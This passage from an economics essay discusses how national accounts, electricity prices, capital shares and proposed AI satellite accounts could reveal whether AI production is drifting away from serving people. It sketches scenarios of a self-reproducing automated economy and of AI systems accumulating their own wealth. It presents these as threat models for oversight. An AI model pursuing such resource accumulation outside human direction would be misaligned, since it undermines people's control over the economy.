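Household consumption looks much more normal. Its share of output was 67.6% in the third quarter, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion, up 6% in a year before adjusting for inflation. If people receive less of the country's income as wages but still buy about two-thirds of its output, they must be paying with something else,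 such as dividends, benefits or borrowed money. The total doesn't show which people are spending.

A fall in this measure would not prove much by itself. Consumption was less than half of output in 1944, when the government rationed goods and urged people to save. In the late nineteenth century, businesses accounted for much of the spending because they were building railways. The measure also leaves out services the government provides itself, so it would drop if families moved their children from private schools to free public ones, even if the children received the same education.

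### AI investment, and what the accounts miss

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI data centres, chips and networks took about 0.8% of US output in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure took about 1.5%, compared with an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. AI is now the main source of growth in private investment. But even if none of the AI infrastructure ever served a person, building it would have diverted less than 1% of that quarter's output from people.

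The accounts also miss part of what the AI industry produces. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives an example in which Nvidia, the American chip designer, pays a foreign factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys the chip, inside a server, for $50,000. Statisticians add $50,000 for the investment and subtract $50,000 for the import. They should also add $30,000 for Nvidia's contribution, but no customs form records an export because the chip never crossed the US border before reaching the server maker. The $30,000 doesn't appear in any other country's output either.

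Official US statistics miss some of the output of chip designers, which makes household consumption look like a larger share of output than it is. Epoch AI estimates that this omission lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, and that the gap could approach two points a year by the end of 2028. One estimate in the report puts the missing output at about $140 billion a year. Adding that would lower the consumption share only from 67.6% to about 67.3%, but the correction would grow with the industry, so the official share could stay reassuringly high for too long.

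*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tries to measure the AI sector as if it were a separate economy that trades with the human one. It estimates the sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the US total. After adjusting for quality, it finds that output grew roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Most of that growth comes from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. The sector did not use 27 times as much land or power, so the growth rate greatly exaggerates how much it took from people. The sector's spending and resource use are better indicators of what is happening to the human share.

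### Electricity, memory and household bills

Electricity is one of those resources. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), or about 1.7% of the roughly 28,000 terawatt-hours the world uses in a year. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). If total world use grows to 33,000 terawatt-hours by then, data centres will use 3% of it and account for about a tenth of the growth.

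Those shares are small globally but can be large locally. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the national statistics office. Nobody can tell from electricity use whose purposes a data centre serves, because the same building may host a hospital's records, stream a film to someone at home and run an AI training experiment.

Prices give an earlier warning, since people can be outbid long before machines use most of the supply. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.1%. But an average can hide larger increases in the prices of goods that people and machines compete for. In PJM, the power grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., the price of reserving generating capacity rose from about $29 per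 megawatt-day to $270 for the year beginning in June 2025. The grid's market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost to data centres, and utilities pass such costs on in household bills. Closures of old power stations and slow approval of new ones also pushed the price up.

The price of ordinary computer memory more than doubled in late 2025 as manufacturers switched to making the kinds that AI servers use. That December, Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply data centres. The price of electricity is more important to watch, because a family can put off buying a laptop more easily than heating its home.

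### Trammell's test of self-replication

None of these figures measures how close machines are to making more machines without human work. Trammell proposes to measure this with what he calls the network-adjusted capital share. In an interview with Epoch AI, he explains it with a $5 cup of coffee. Perhaps $1 goes to the café's workers, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. Those suppliers also divide their money between workers, owners and their own suppliers. The network-adjusted capital share is the fraction of the $5 that ends up with owners of capital instead of workers once every payment is traced back along the chain. If it reached 100%, he says, the product would still get made even if everyone on Earth died.

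Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip plant pays 20 cents of each dollar to workers, keeps 40 cents for its owners and spends 40 cents on machine tools. The toolmaker pays 50 cents to workers, keeps 30 cents and spends 20 cents on chips. If *c* and *m* are the capital shares for chips and machine tools, then

*c* = 0.4 + 0.4*m*

*m* = 0.3 + 0.2*c*

This gives 57% for chips and 41% for machine tools. If the chip plant then replaces all its workers and its owners keep the money that had gone to wages, *c* rises only to 78%, because the toolmaker still employs people. It reaches 100% only when both firms have automated. For a whole economy, economists solve one such equation for each industry, using statistical agencies' tables of what industries buy from each other.

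For semiconductors, Trammell finds that the split between capital and labour has always been about 50-50. He notes, however, that some American industries are less automated than their Japanese counterparts, and the detailed tables come out only every five years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same kind of tables to estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with present production methods, if it concentrated on the industries it needs to reproduce itself. Such an economy could grow 32-fold before the next detailed tables came out.

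The test can also give a false alarm. Profits count as capital income, so the share rises if a chip designer raises its prices, even if nobody has automated anything. Even a share of 99% would not mean that the loop had closed, since production could still stop if the last few technicians left. The test also does not show who receives the output, because people who owned a fully automated chip industry could take all the proceeds and spend them.

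Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows a broader version of the test along with other signs that AI is transforming growth. As of July 2026, the capital share in electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest capital share in any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century. Of the 12 indicators, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence, but the researchers saw nothing decisive.

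The two strong indicators, capital's share of total income and the share of software and research in business assets, call for some caution. Both have been rising since before the AI boom. The lab compares each with what would be likely if it had stayed near its 2010 level, so the continuation of an older trend can count as strong evidence.

### Who owns the AI, and who decides what it buys

*The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the bank MUFG, puts the US share of the most advanced AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, and reports that Nvidia controls over 80% of the market for AI chips. These figures show how few governments and companies could direct the industry, or tax it. They are a poor guide to who receives the income, because a pension saver in Norway may own part of Nvidia. To find out who receives it, statisticians would have to trace share ownership through funds and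 private companies to households.

Purchases made without a person are even harder to count. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents that can carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight may spread through the economy in the coming decade. But supermarkets already reorder milk automatically, and computers bid for advertising space millions of times a second, so a rising count could mean only that shops had better software. It would be more useful to record who set each system's budget, whether that person can cancel it, and who can withdraw any money left over. Banks could collect some of this information when an agent opens an account.

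AI research is the clearest case of AI output going into more AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The company does not sell this work, so statisticians can only value it at what it cost.

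People still choose the goals. Researchers assign the agents' tasks, and OpenAI expects to sell the resulting models to human customers. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could also choose the research questions. The completion rate would not reveal this change, so OpenAI would have to report how many projects an agent proposed and how many of those proposals a person rejected.

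### Whether people can still refuse

Rejections outside the laboratory are also informative. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres (41 in 10 states, by CNBC's count) and sided against the data centres in nearly every one (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

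Voters can still deny data centres land and electricity, at least one town at a time, but developers can try another town or country. It would help to know how much of the rejected capacity gets built elsewhere within a few years, and whether courts and state governments let the votes stand. If most of it is built elsewhere, the votes will have protected some neighbourhoods without much changing how much land and electricity the industry uses.

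### Korinek's list of early signs

In his 2018 slides, Korinek listed developments that would be consistent with the rise of AI systems as economic agents. Most have since occurred or continued.

| Sign on the 2018 list | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Inputs that AI systems need most become more expensive, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley | Partly. Memory and generating capacity became scarce, which were not among his examples |
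| The labour share falls | Yes, to a record low |
| What machines absorb gets cheaper faster than what people consume | Yes for computing, but not recently for memory or power |
| Growth and real interest rates are high when measured in the goods machines use | Yes for growth, and probably for interest rates |
| Resources accumulate in high technology | Yes, although computing and communications equipment has only regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s |

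As an example of the interest-rate sign, suppose a bank pays 4% a year. If the things a person buys become 2.1% more expensive, her savings buy about 1.9% more after a year. If the things a machine uses become 30% cheaper, the same savings buy about 49% more of them (1.04 / 0.7 ≈ 1.49). An AI system that kept its own money would therefore gain far more from saving than a person would, which is one reason its share of wealth could grow.

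Korinek's early estimates already showed such a gap. According to the Darden School of Business, he found double-digit growth in the machine-driven economy over two decades, while the human-driven economy was relatively stagnant in the second decade. But that growth began when computers plainly worked for people, and each sign on the list would also appear in an ordinary technology boom. The list is therefore better at ruling out a shift towards machines than at confirming one. If the labour share had risen and investment had moved out of computing, there would be little to worry about.

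### Telling the two kinds of investment apart

Current data show that AI investment is still a small part of output, but they cannot separate heavy investment for expected human customers from production for AI's own use. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on a data centre in 2026. One will use it to tutor schoolchildren. The other will use it to design chips for its next data centre, then use that one to design the next, without ever selling anything to a person. Both appear in the 2026 national accounts as $10 billion of investment, largely offset by imported equipment. Both also use electricity, bid for memory chips and, if they succeed, raise capital's share of income.

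The best way to tell them apart would be to track what each data centre produces after it opens and work out how much reaches people within a fixed time. Suppose a round of investment lasts two years. In each round, a company passes 70% of its output to people and puts 30% into the next data centre, which divides its output in the same way. Leaving aside any profit on the investment, 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, of the original output reaches people within ten years. If the company reinvests 99% each time, the figure is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The time limit is essential because without it even the second company would eventually pass on everything.

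Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes Korinek and McKelvey's recommendation that statistical agencies start separate "satellite accounts" for AI, which could provide such a measure. The accounts could show how computing time is divided between services for households, services for firms and governments that serve people, and work on further AI. They could also record how much AI companies pay to human owners and in tax. It would be normal for a data centre in its first year to put a large share of its computing time into further AI. If the share were just as large after ten years, and payouts to people had not grown, demand from human customers would no longer be a convincing explanation for it.
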